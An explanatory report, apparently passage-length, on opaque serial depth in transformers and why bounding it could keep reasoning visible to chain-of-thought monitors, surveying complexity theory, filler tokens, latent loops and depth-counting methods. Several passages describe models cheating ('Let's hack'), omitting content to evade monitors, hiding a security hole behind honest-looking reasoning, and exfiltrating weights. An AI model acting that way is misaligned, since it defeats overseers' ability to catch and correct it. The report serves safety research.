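# Limiting the serial computation a language model does between visible tokens

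## What is serial computation per token, and why might it matter for safety?

Serial computation per token is the amount of work a language model can do in sequence, with each step using the result of the one before, between one piece of visible text and the next. In a transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models, the network's design fixes this amount. A model that needs a longer chain of steps has to write down intermediate results and continue from them. People can read this text, and developers run automated monitors over it. Safety researchers therefore think the length of the unwritten chain is worth knowing, and perhaps worth limiting.

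### Inside a transformer

A language model works on tokens, which Quanta Magazine (2025) describes as whole words, fragments of words or single characters. The model turns each token into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. These lists then pass through a stack of layers, perhaps 80 in a large model. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings information to each position from earlier positions, so at the word "it" the network can use information about the noun that "it" refers to. A small feed-forward network then works on each position separately.

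Each part adds its result to the list of numbers instead of overwriting it, and researchers call the running total at each position the residual stream. (A course page from the Bau Lab, an academic research group, credits the idea to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a post by the AI company Anthropic.) A hidden state is the contents of the residual stream at one position after a given layer. After the final layer, the model converts the last hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws a token using those probabilities. A forward pass is a single run of the network, from the input tokens to the next token.

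The software appends the new token to the text and runs the network on that position only. For every layer and every earlier position, it keeps two sets of numbers that attention needs, the keys and the values, in the KV cache. In an ordinary transformer, the cache only saves time, because earlier positions never take in anything from later ones and recomputing them would give the same numbers.

Chain of thought (CoT) is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. At first users got models to write it by asking them to think out loud, which helped the models solve more problems. Developers now train "reasoning models" to write at length before they act or answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from most of the leading AI companies and several safety institutes, points out that the reward in this training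 depends on the final result, and normally nothing grades the chain of thought directly. The chain of thought can therefore contain things that training has taught the model to keep out of its answers, including an intention to misbehave. For example, models caught cheating on a task have written "Let's hack" in their chains of thought.

This makes it possible to use a CoT monitor, an automated system that reads the chain of thought and flags anything suspicious, so that someone can block the action, replace it with a safer one or investigate. A system's monitorability is how reliably monitors can catch it misbehaving. It is the subject of *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models.

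### Serial work and parallel work

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) uses Sudoku to distinguish parallel work from serial work. In an easy puzzle, a solver can fill many of the blanks independently, so ten people could divide them up. In a hard puzzle, each blank depends on others, so nine of the ten people would have to wait. A set of easy puzzles may take the same total effort as one hard puzzle, but adding people speeds up only the easy set.

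The same split exists for a transformer. To count how often the word "river" occurs in a text of a thousand words, it can check every word at the same time and then pool the results through attention, so a few layers are enough. Now suppose it has to take a starting number, halve it if it is even or triple it and add one if it is odd, and do this a thousand times. Each step needs the result of the previous one, so there is no obvious way to jump to the end, and making the network wider, with more numbers in each list, does not help much.

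Serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations in which each operation needs the previous one's result. Counting words has a small serial depth, while the number game has a large one. Machine learning researchers usually measure computation by counting arithmetic operations, and Liu and colleagues criticize this measure because it hides the difference. They also acknowledge two ways in which theory can overstate the obstacle to solving a problem in parallel. A problem may be serial in its general form but have a parallel shortcut that covers most cases that come up in practice, and an approximate answer found in parallel may be good enough. Both will matter later in this report because trained networks are very good at finding shortcuts.

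### Up and sideways, never down

Positions in the text are numbered from left to right, and layers from bottom to top. The hidden state at position 200 after layer 30 feeds into layer 31 at the same position and, through attention, at later positions such as 250. It cannot reach layer 30 or lower at any position, because those layers take their input only from below. So every step along a path goes up one layer, whether or not it also goes to the right.

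A path that starts at the bottom of an 80-layer model therefore ends after at most 80 moves. A longer text adds many parallel paths, but none is longer than 80 moves. The KV cache does not raise this limit, because each layer can read only what the cache holds for that same layer at earlier positions. If the model works something out at layer 70, later positions can use it only from layer 71 onward, which leaves them ten layers to process it.

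Information from a model's upper layers can return to its lower layers only when the model emits a token, whose embedding enters the first layer at the next position. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) describes paths that bypass visible tokens as going "up" or "right", while only the token leads down. In a recorded talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak asks the audience to trace a path from an upper-layer activation to a lower-layer one later in the text. Every such path goes through a visible token.

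Suppose an 80-layer model writes 1,000 tokens. Each forward pass contributes up to 80 layer-steps in sequence, and each token becomes input to the next pass, so the longest chain in the run has up to 80,000 layer-steps. But that chain passes through a readable token every 80 layer-steps. If the same model has to answer in a single token, straight after the question, it gets at most 80 layer-steps in sequence, however long the question is.

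(A layer is a rough unit. It contains multiplications and long sums, and people can disagree about whether a normalisation step counts as a layer of its own. Brown-Cohen and colleagues for this reason count elementary operations in a circuit instead. Layers are good enough for following the argument.)

A token also carries far less information than a hidden state. With a vocabulary of 130,000, choosing one token conveys at most log₂(130,000) bits, or about 17. One of the model designs that Brown-Cohen and colleagues analyse has fairly small hidden states of 2,048 numbers. At 16 bits per number, each hidden state holds 32,768 bits, nearly two thousand times as much as a token. All 1,000 tokens in the example together convey at most 17,000 bits, about half of what fits into one of these hidden states. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* points out that the information is lost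 in two stages. The model first compresses the hidden state into probabilities over tokens, and sampling a single token then discards most of the information in those probabilities.

This ratio may overstate the bottleneck, because the 32,768 bits are storage space and nobody knows how much of it a network uses. Each forward pass can also draw on earlier computation, since the KV cache carries rich information to the upper layers of later positions. Only the path from upper layers back to lower ones is narrow. But a long chain of reasoning has to use that path repeatedly, which is why engineers keep looking for designs that avoid it.

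All of this describes the ordinary transformer. Some newer designs feed hidden states back to the first layer, or let early layers read what later layers have stored, so information can move from later layers to earlier ones without passing through text.

### Why hard tasks might force a model to think aloud

Korbak and colleagues build a safety argument on this flow of information. The most severe harms an AI system might cause, such as carrying out a sophisticated cyberattack or copying its own weights out of a company's servers unnoticed, require planning, which requires working memory to store intermediate results and build on them. On tasks difficult enough to need a long chain of steps, a transformer must use its chain of thought as that memory. Humans can by default understand the chain of thought, because the model first learned language by predicting human text and so tends to use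 words as people do. Korbak and colleagues call this combination the externalized reasoning property.

Some of these steps are better supported than others. The claim about working memory follows from the architecture, provided "long enough" means longer than the stack of layers. The claim that people can read the text rests on observation, and it could stop being true. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a model might come to use tokens with private meanings that nobody can decode. They leave open whether the worst harms need long reasoning, and they expect that some will not, especially as people give AI systems more high-stakes work. A system that already controls something important may be able to cause severe harm with a single bad decision.

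A model that has to write out some of its reasoning may still leave out the incriminating part. For example, an agent writing a long program may need thousands of tokens of visible working, but the decision to leave a security hole in it might fit into a single forward pass. The visible text would then look like honest engineering. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. The architecture guarantees only that long chains of reasoning appear somewhere in the visible text. That guarantee covers a harmful plan only if the plan itself requires a long chain, or is tied closely enough to the long part of the work to leave traces there.

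The paper also distinguishes two reasons why a model's thinking might be visible. The model may be unable to do the task without writing (necessity), or it may be able to but tend to write its thoughts down anyway (propensity). For example, a model can often multiply two small numbers without showing the working, but may still show it because training has made that a habit. Monitors benefit in both cases, but a habit is much easier to lose. Penalizing long answers during training might remove it, or the model might pick up from its training data or instructions that it is being monitored and learn to leave things out.

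In his talk, Korbak presents necessity as the more theoretical reason and propensity as the more empirical one. His evidence for propensity is that models often fail when told to keep certain information out of their chain of thought. That evidence has been getting weaker. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's tests, reports that recent models are better than earlier ones at omitting content when instructed, though they still struggle to keep doing so when the reasoning runs to tens of thousands of words.

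A limit on serial computation can make it necessary for a model to write out its reasoning on certain tasks, but it doesn't affect what the model writes when it could do without. It is unclear how much of the success of current monitors comes from this necessity, as Korbak and colleagues acknowledge. If most of it comes from a habit of writing out reasoning, a model could keep the same depth and still become much harder to monitor.

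### Four quantities that people confuse

Public argument about this subject conflates several things that can vary independently. The table uses the 80-layer model again, with a prompt of 2,000 tokens and an output of 1,000.

| Quantity | What it counts | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Depth per token | Layers in sequence within one forward pass | 80 |
| Opaque depth over the whole answer | The longest chain anywhere in the run that passes through no readable token | 80 |
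| Total computation | Every use of a layer at every position, in sequence or side by side | About 240,000 |
| Reasoning ability | Which problems the model can solve | Unknown without testing |

Depth per token and opaque depth over the whole answer are equal here. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the safety research group Redwood Research, states this as a general rule for models that reason in readable text. Opaque depth does not rise when the model writes more, or when it summarises its work so far in text and continues from the summary. If the same model instead fed its last hidden state back into the first layer, in place of a token, for 1,000 steps, each pass would still have 80 layers, but the opaque depth of the answer would be 80,000.

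Anyone who quotes a depth therefore has to say whether it is for one token or for a whole answer. This issue came up in September 2026, after the news outlet *The Information* reported that OpenAI's Astra model used "recurrent depth", which means running the same layers several times before emitting a token. According to Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. MBaert (2026), in *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument for CoT monitorability*, objected that the reply did not make clear which depth it meant. In some looped designs, the per-token depth stays small while the opaque depth grows with every token the model writes. The ambiguity in Pachocki's reply is not evidence that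 Astra works this way.

It is even easier to change total computation without changing depth. If the prompt grows from 2,000 tokens to 20,000, the model does several times as much computation, but there are still 80 layers between one written token and the next. Widening every layer also adds computation without adding depth. A law or company policy that capped arithmetic operations would therefore not reliably limit the serial reasoning a model does between visible tokens.

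People care about a model's reasoning ability, and depth only sets an upper limit on it. Two models with the same number of layers can differ greatly in how much useful work they do in each layer. 凤凰网科技 reports that in AISI's tests, Astra solved mathematics problems without written working that would take a competition-standard student about 40 minutes, while the best of the earlier models tested managed problems of about 6 minutes. Nothing suggests that depth rose nearly sevenfold between those models and Astra. If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra is at most twice as deep as GPT-4. OpenAI's other recent models may have been shallower than GPT-4, in which case Sheffield and colleagues think a two- or threefold increase in depth is possible. Greater depth might explain part of the improvement and better training the rest, but outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed.

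Serial depth is a poor measure of ability, and Sheffield and colleagues do not present it as one. They want developers to report it alongside direct tests of what models can do without writing out their reasoning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues state the goal in terms of depth alone. They want a system to have high serial depth overall, so that it can work through hard problems, but low opaque serial depth, so that it does this work where people can see it.

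### What a safety case would ask of the number

A safety case is a report that gives a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) borrows the practice from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where it is common. AISI divides a safety case into a precise claim about what "safe" means, the evidence, and an argument that connects the evidence to the claim.

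A safety case based on a depth limit might claim that a particular model cannot plan and carry out a particular kind of sabotage without visible reasoning. The evidence would include a figure for the model's opaque depth. The hardest part is showing that this evidence supports the claim, since 80 layers may be enough for one dangerous task and far too few for another. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) therefore calls for testing which dangerous tasks a model can do with no chain of thought, regardless of what its architecture is supposed to allow.

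Whether limiting opaque depth is useful depends on whether people can measure it consistently, whether developers can limit it, and what they would give up by doing so. The exchange over Astra was about a number that nobody had defined in public. Sheffield and colleagues argue that their version of the measure depends only on the architecture, the training recipe and how the model will run, so a developer or regulator could apply a limit before anyone has paid for the training. According to Hashim, looping the layers gets more performance out of a smaller, cheaper model. A company that gave up looping would therefore have to accept a weaker model, pay for a bigger one, or let the model write more.

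## What can a network of limited depth not compute?

The 80-layer model in the last section can do at most 80 layer-steps in sequence before it emits a token. Complexity theorists studied limits of this kind long before transformers existed, using circuits, which are networks of simple gates. Each gate computes one bit from the bits that feed into it. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one of them is, and a NOT gate flips its single input. A circuit's size is the number of gates in it. Its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, which is its serial depth counted in gates.

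### Four classes of problems

A circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so theorists study a problem using a family of circuits, one for each input length n, and ask how size and depth have to grow with n. They usually let the size grow polynomially, which means no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. They often require the family to be uniform, meaning that one simple program can print the circuit for any n. Without that rule, a family could have the answers to an unsolvable problem built in, one for each length.

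| Class | Circuits of polynomial size with | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Constant depth; AND and OR gates with any number of inputs | Does the word "river" occur in this text? |
| TC0 | Constant depth; also majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1 | Does "river" occur more often than "lake"? |
| NC1 | Depth proportional to log n; gates with at most two inputs | In what order do five cups end up after n shuffles? |
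| P | Any depth; these are the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time | What does this circuit output for these inputs? |

Any problem in one of these classes also belongs to the classes further down the table. Theorists proved in the 1980s that AC0 is smaller than TC0, because constant-depth circuits of AND and OR gates cannot compute a majority at polynomial size. Nobody has proved that any of the other classes differ. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, August 2026), a survey, lists whether TC0 equals P as an open question. If they were equal, every problem in P would have circuits of constant depth. Most theorists think this is very unlikely, but many of the results below depend on it being false.

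### One forward pass as a shallow circuit

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that uniform TC0 circuits can compute anything a transformer computes in one forward pass. They assumed that the number of layers stays fixed as the input length n grows, and that each hidden state holds a number of bits proportional to log n. A hidden state can then store a position, since 20 bits can identify any one of a million tokens, but it can't store a copy of a long input.

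The proof relies on lookup tables. If a hidden state has c·log₂ n bits, for some constant c, it has only n^c possible values, so a circuit can compute any function of it with a lookup table. The circuit has one AND gate for each possible value, which outputs 1 only when the state has that value. For each output bit, an OR gate combines the AND gates for the values where that bit should be 1. With NOT gates on the inputs, the table has depth 3 and polynomial size. This works for any function, so it applies whatever the network has learned.

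In each layer, attention first scores every pair of positions. The circuit computes each score with a table that takes two hidden states, and it can handle all pairs at once. Attention then has to add up n numbers. Threshold gates (a generalisation of majority gates) can do this at a constant depth, d⊕, but a table can't, because n numbers together have far too many bits. The circuit needs two such sums, one to scale the attention weights and one to combine the hidden states using those weights, with another table in between. A last table replaces the feed-forward network. Each layer therefore needs three tables and two sums, with a total depth of 9 + 2d⊕. With one more table for the embeddings, a network of d layers becomes a circuit of depth 3 + (9 + 2d⊕)d. For 80 layers, the depth is 723 + 160d⊕, however long the input is.

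If TC0 is smaller than P, no transformer of fixed depth can solve every problem in P in a single forward pass. Merrill and Sabharwal name solving systems of linear equations as one problem that such a transformer would be unable to solve. They also suggest that any architecture as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits. Training at large scale depends on that parallelism, so designers can't easily give it up.

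Real models may be weaker still, since they store each number in 16 or 32 bits however long the text is. Li, Liu and colleagues proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) that a forward pass falls within AC0 if the number of bits stays constant and the network rounds after every addition. On long enough inputs, such a network cannot tell whether a count is odd or even.

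### What written steps add

A chain of thought gets around these limits because each token the model writes goes back into the first layer. Li and colleagues proved that a transformer of constant depth can simulate any circuit with T gates if it writes T tokens first. In their construction, the model computes one gate per token. The position embedding, a list of numbers that marks a token's place in the text, also holds the type of the next gate and the positions of its two inputs. Attention fetches those inputs, the feed-forward network applies the gate, and the model writes the result. For example, if a circuit flips its first input and then applies AND to the result and the second input, the model would write 1 and then 1 again for the inputs 0 and 1. The result is non-uniform, meaning that each input length needs its own weights, because the position embeddings contain the circuit.

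*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) works out how a transformer's power grows with the number of steps when the same weights are used for all input lengths. Its constructions assume an idealised form of attention, split equally among the best-matching positions, and a small change to how the network normalises its hidden states.

A logarithmic number of steps, about 10 for an input of 1,000 tokens, adds little. Li and colleagues showed that it leaves the transformer inside TC0, because a circuit can try every possible chain in parallel and keep the one in which each token is what the network would have written. If there are only two possible tokens, 10 steps give 1,024 chains. (With a vocabulary of 130,000 they give about 10^51. That still counts as polynomial, since it is roughly n^17, but no one could build the circuit. The theorem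 does not mean that ten tokens of reasoning are useless to a real model.)

With a linear number of steps, about 1,000 in this example, a transformer can simulate any finite automaton, a machine that reads its input one symbol at a time and stores only which of a fixed number of states it is in. With a polynomial number of steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P. Merrill and Sabharwal proved this by having a transformer simulate a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, which moves along a tape reading and writing symbols. Each written token records one step of the machine. The tape is too long to store in a hidden state, so, as Kolaitis and Sengupta explain, the network adds up all the moves so far to get the machine's current place on the tape, finds the last time the machine was there, and reads the symbol it wrote then.

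### A thousand shuffles in ten rounds

Imagine five cups in a row and a list of 1,000 shuffles, each of which is one of the 120 ways to rearrange the cups. To find where the cups end up, a person would follow them through the shuffles one at a time, which takes 1,000 sequential steps.

A much shallower method combines the shuffles in pairs. Any two consecutive shuffles are equivalent to a single shuffle, which can be looked up in a table with 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries without knowing where the cups are. So one can combine the first shuffle with the second, the third with the fourth and so on, all at the same time, which leaves 500 shuffles. The next rounds leave 250, 125, 63, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and finally 1. This takes 999 lookups in total, but only 10 rounds.

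In theory, this is a very hard problem for a network of constant depth. David Barrington proved in 1986 that one can translate every problem in NC1 into a list of shuffles of five items, so a constant-depth method for the cups would make TC0 and NC1 equal. (With four cups or fewer, algebra provides such a method.) But real networks have more than ten layers. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, constructed transformers that follow any finite automaton through n symbols with 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers, where the brackets mean rounding up. For 1,000 shuffles this comes to 45 layers. An 80-layer network could handle 262,144 shuffles in one forward pass, and a 32-layer network 64. (The paper's introduction gives about 440,000 and 107, because it leaves out the rounding.)

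They also tested whether training finds such solutions. They trained networks of 6 to 24 layers on 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 permutations of five items, using only the 60 permutations that consist of an even number of swaps. They then recorded how far into a sequence the best network of each depth stayed at least 95% accurate. The formula 4.8·log₂ n − 15.8 closely fits the depth needed for n permutations (r² = 0.93). By this formula, 6 layers are enough for 23 permutations and 24 layers for about 310. A thousand would take 32 layers, more than they tested. Widening the network helped far less. Each doubling of the width of a 6-layer network added about 7 permutations, so if the trend held, reaching 1,000 would take hidden states of more than 10^43 numbers.

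A model may therefore be able to do a task that looks like 1,000 serial steps in 30 to 45 layers, without writing anything down. To estimate how much a model would have to write for a task, one needs to know the shallowest method for doing it, which may be very different from the method a person would use.

Finding a route through a road network has a similar shortcut. The method first records which towns are directly connected, then which pairs are at most two roads apart via a town in the middle, then at most four, then eight, and so on. In the same paper, Merrill and Sabharwal turned this into a transformer with 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers for n towns. It also needs n³ blank tokens to work in. For 100 towns, that means 32 layers and a million blanks, so the length of the text is a more serious obstacle than the depth.

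### Evaluating a circuit

Now suppose the model reads a description of a circuit with 1,000 gates, along with the values of its inputs, and has to give the output. Combining steps in pairs worked for the cups because 500 shuffles in a row amount to one of only 120 shuffles. But if the model combined gates this way, its summary of the last 500 would have to give the output for every combination of values that the first 500 might pass on, and there can be 2^500 combinations.

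That rules out only one shortcut, and the evidence that there is no other is indirect. Circuit evaluation is P-complete, which means one can translate any problem in P into it. NC is the class of problems that circuits of polynomial size can solve at a depth of some fixed power of log n. If circuit evaluation were in NC, everything in P would be too, including many problems for which nobody has found a fast parallel method. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that, unless NC equals P, even a transformer whose depth grows as a power of log n cannot evaluate circuits in general. By the construction described above, a transformer can evaluate them if it writes one token per gate.

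How hard a circuit is for a given network to evaluate depends on the circuit's depth, not its number of gates. If the 1,000 gates form only ten levels, a network can work through them level by level. In their 2022 paper, Merrill and Sabharwal constructed a transformer that evaluates any threshold circuit of a fixed depth when given the circuit as text.

Li and colleagues trained small transformers on circuit evaluation, on composing permutations of five items, and on repeated squaring, where the network squares a number repeatedly and keeps only the remainder after division by a prime. Without a chain of thought, accuracy on the permutations was mostly about 20%, no better than guessing a number from one to five. With a chain of thought, even shallow networks did well on all three tasks. To check whether the chain helped simply by giving the network more to learn from, they also trained networks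 to output the running result at every position without feeding it back in as input. These networks did better than ones trained on the final answer alone, but worse than those with a chain of thought, and the gap was largest for shallow networks.

### Blank tokens

Filler tokens, such as a row of dots, have no relevant content but give the network more positions to compute in. In *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved that fixed-depth transformers with a polynomial number of filler tokens can solve exactly the problems in TC0. Filler tokens don't raise the upper limit, because they add no depth. The new part of the result is that a transformer with enough filler tokens can reach that limit.

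It works because n³ blanks provide one position for every combination of three input tokens. For example, to find out whether any three of 100 numbers add up to zero, a network could use a million blanks, check one combination at each, and pool the results through attention.

London and Kanade (2025) proved in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* that a transformer with constant precision and width growing only as log n can compute all of AC0 with the extra positions that pause tokens provide, but just part of it without them. In their experiments, two-layer transformers learned to tell whether a count was odd or even when they had pause tokens and appeared unable to without them. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) identifies numeric precision and depth as major factors in what padded transformers can compute.

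A model could do more parallel computation if it writes meaningless filler tokens before answering than if it answers directly, though this doesn't establish how much trained models gain from filler. On problems such as circuit evaluation, filler tokens cannot replace a written chain of thought for inputs of every length unless TC0 equals P.

### Hidden loops compared with text

A transformer can gain depth without generating text, either by looping its layers or by feeding hidden states back in place of tokens, as the Coconut design does. Xu and Sato (2026), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, call both methods latent thought and compare them with written reasoning.

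Xu and Sato treat a task as a graph of operations, much like a circuit. A model that writes its reasoning needs a number of tokens proportional to the size of the graph, since it records one result at a time. A latent model needs a number of iterations proportional to the graph's depth, because its hidden states can hold many results at once. A graph of 1,000 operations in ten levels would take on the order of 1,000 tokens or ten iterations. However, the latent model needs more width to do this, and in their construction its parameter count grows with the number of operations.

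In their experiments, a looped transformer composed 64 permutations perfectly with six iterations, which is exactly the number of rounds needed to combine 64 items in pairs. With four iterations, its accuracy was 0.8%, about the 1 in 120 expected from guessing. The model with a chain of thought needed 32 steps and failed with 16. The results were less clear-cut for edit distance, the smallest number of changes that turns one string into another. The looped model reached 90.7% with eight iterations, while the chain of thought reached 94.8% with 64 steps.

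Written reasoning has an advantage over latent thought on some problems where random sampling helps, because latent thought has no random element until the model emits a token. For example, a model can estimate how many solutions a logical formula has by writing down random candidates and checking what fraction work. Xu and Sato proved that some such estimates are possible with a polynomial number of written steps but not with a polynomial number of latent ones, assuming that randomised methods of approximate counting are more powerful than deterministic ones. The advantage comes from the sampling, so it might disappear if a designer gave the latent model random numbers.

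For most of the tasks they tested, though, a hidden loop did in a few iterations what took dozens of tokens in writing.

### A limit without conjectures

In *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) proved a limit on function composition without relying on unproved conjectures, which makes their theorem preferable as a basis for a safety argument to one that does rely on them. In function composition, the answer to each lookup determines what the network must look up next. For example, a text might list each patient's doctor, each doctor's hospital and each hospital's director, and then ask for the director of the hospital where a given patient's doctor works. An earlier paper, *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024), had shown that a single layer cannot reliably compose two functions if they have more possible inputs than the layer has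 parameters.

Chen and colleagues consider a transformer with L layers that must do L lookups in a row. The prompt gives the largest table first and the query last, so the positions that hold the tables cannot use the query. Chen and colleagues model the parts of the prompt as players in a line, with one round of communication per layer. In each round the players may exchange only a few bits, and they forget whatever came from players later in the prompt. The proof shows that after each round, there is still a large set of possible tables that the later players cannot tell apart. After L rounds, this set still contains tables that lead to different answers, so the last player cannot always be right.

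A small network can do the task easily with one more layer, or with only a single layer if it writes out L steps. This is an unusually sharp result about depth, but it applies only if the number of attention heads, times the dimension of each head, times the bits of precision, is at most n^(2^(−4L)), where n is the number of tokens in the prompt. For two layers and a million tokens, that limit is about 1.06. A two-layer network with a product of 1,000, which is tiny by current standards, would need a prompt of at least 10^768 tokens before the theorem applied. The theorem therefore proves that depth matters in principle, but it doesn't limit any network that people could build.

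### From theorems to trained networks

The other theorems have a similar problem with size, because they describe what happens as n grows without bound. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that a transformer may easily solve the supposedly impossible problems when n is small. For an input of a million tokens, log₂ n is about 20. An 80-layer network has four times that many layers, so in practice it is closer to the networks of logarithmic depth, which can follow the shuffles, unlike networks of constant depth. A gap between NC and P would be more relevant to such a network, but nobody knows at what input length that gap would begin to matter.

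The proof about a single forward pass allows very large circuits. The hidden state from the last section has 32,768 bits, so a lookup table for it needs 2^32,768 rows. If the number of tokens, n, is a million, that is about n^1,640. Ordinary multiplication circuits would need far fewer gates. But a circuit of the size that the proof allows could compute any function of an input of about 1,900 tokens at a depth of 3, so the bound, taken literally, rules out nothing for prompts of that length.

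The unproved conjectures are a minor worry compared with this. Few theorists expect TC0 to equal P, and even if they were equal, the constant-depth circuits might be far too large to build.

Most of the theorems also concern worst cases. A network that fails on one input in a billion has not solved the problem in the theorists' sense, but it might be good enough for someone planning a cyberattack. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, deal with this by asking about average accuracy. They define the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy that any circuit of constant depth and polynomial size can reach on random inputs. For long sequences of the 60 even permutations of five items, they put the ceiling at chance. (This has to assume that TC0 and NC1 differ, since otherwise a constant-depth circuit could compose the permutations exactly.)

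He and colleagues then prove that replacing a model's chain of thought with filler, or with anything else that does not depend on the chain's content, lowers accuracy to the ceiling or below, however the model was trained. They also prove that no constant-depth computation can produce such a chain. On such a task, a model therefore can't settle on the answer in one pass and write out the steps afterward. However, the proof also holds if nobody can read the chain.

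Their experiments used small transformers, mostly with four layers. Those trained with a chain of thought composed sequences of every length tested, from 8 to 128, but fell to chance when the researchers erased the chain. Those trained without one did well on short sequences and failed on longer ones, though deeper networks could handle longer sequences before failing. He and colleagues also erased the chains of openly available reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and accuracy on two sets of competition mathematics problems fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. That result is harder to interpret because nobody knows how well a forward pass could do on such problems. A model that has learned to work in writing may do badly without its text because it hasn't practised answering directly, even if a forward pass could in principle solve the problem.

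A theorem that a network cannot do something holds however people train it, while a construction shows only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them. Training does find many shallow solutions. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) reports that ordinary training leads shallow transformers to replace long sequences of automaton steps with a few parallel layers. The networks that Merrill and Sabharwal trained on permutations used only slightly more layers per doubling of the length than their hand-built solution. But London and Kanade's two-layer networks seemed unable to learn to tell odd from even without pause tokens. A safety argument shouldn't rely on training to miss a solution that exists, because a better training method might find it.

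The theorems also don't help a developer choose a limit, because they treat 10 layers and 10,000 layers alike as constant depth, even though the number of layers determines how many shuffles a model can follow without writing anything down. To set a limit, a developer has to count the sequential operations in a particular network on inputs of a particular length.

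## How is opaque serial depth defined and calculated?

Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a method for this count in March 2026, and Sheffield and colleagues published a variant in September. Both methods count gates, and circuit depth depends only on the function the network computes, so a company can't halve its figure by counting each pair of layers as one.

### The shallowest circuit of a reasonable size

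In the last section, the wires of a circuit carried bits. In the circuits of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, each wire carries a number, and there are two kinds of gate:

- An associative operation on two numbers, such as adding them, multiplying them or taking the larger one. (Associative means that grouping makes no difference, as in (a + b) + c = a + (b + c).)
- A function of a single number that consists of analytic pieces, meaning that a power series describes each piece. Examples are the exponential function and ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others alone.

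Each gate counts as one step. In a circuit that works on bits, multiplying two B-bit numbers would take depth proportional to log B, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume every network uses the same fixed precision and leave this factor out. A network with far more bits per number would need a different count, since one very long number can hold many intermediate results.

The depth of a network is the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function, considering only circuits whose size is polynomial in the network's number of parameters:

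Depth(f) = min over circuits C of polynomial size [ max over paths P in C ( length of P ) ]

Taking the minimum keeps needlessly serial code from inflating a network's depth. Adding 1,024 numbers one at a time takes 1,023 sequential steps. Adding them in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on, takes ten, so the sum adds at most ten steps to the network's depth.

The size limit is needed because lookup tables can compute any function. With two-input gates, a table for n inputs has a depth of about n and a size that grows exponentially with n. (The tables in the last section had a depth of 3 because their gates could take any number of inputs.) Suppose a network feeds its hidden states back into itself a billion times before it answers. A table stores only the final answers, so without a size limit, the network's opaque serial depth would be at most about the length of its input,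 regardless of the number of repetitions.

For today's transformers, the limit makes little difference. Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, can take in 32,768 tokens of 1,152 numbers each, or about 38 million numbers in total. A lookup table would therefore be far deeper than the network's own circuit, which is a few thousand steps deep. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that other artificial shortcuts may fit within the limit. They suggest that people using the measure for practical decisions should perhaps consider only circuits that experts judge to be natural.

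### From one forward pass to a whole answer

To cover a whole answer, Brown-Cohen and colleagues join all of its forward passes into one large circuit, with a copy of the network for each output token. The person doing the calculation then marks the points in this circuit that people can interpret. In an ordinary language model, these are the tokens of the prompt and the output. (What should qualify is a question for the next section.)

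Each marked point is a function of the marked points before it. The opaque serial depth of the system is the largest depth, as defined above, of any of these functions. In an ordinary transformer, the last token has the greatest depth because attention sums over the most positions there. The opaque serial depth of a long answer is therefore the depth of one forward pass at full length. For L layers, S tokens and hidden states of d numbers, it grows in proportion to L(log S + log d).

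### Why the published figures are upper bounds

Nobody has a practical way to find the shallowest circuit for a large network, because that would mean ruling out every shallower one. But the depth of any circuit that computes the same function is an upper bound on the minimum depth. Splitting the large operations in the network's code into small gates produces such a circuit.

The algorithm of Brown-Cohen and colleagues starts at a marked point and works backwards through the operations that produced it, stopping whenever it reaches another marked point. Each operation's total is its own depth plus the largest total among the operations that feed into it. Adding n numbers has a depth of log₂ n, rounded up, because the numbers can be added in pairs.

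They illustrate this with a tiny network that has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

1. Each unit in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies ReLU. All four units work at the same time, so this takes 2 steps.
2. Each unit in the second hidden layer multiplies four numbers by weights (1 step), adds up the four products (2 steps) and applies ReLU (1 step). This takes 4 steps.
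3. The output multiplies four numbers by weights (1 step) and adds the products (2 steps), which takes 3 steps.

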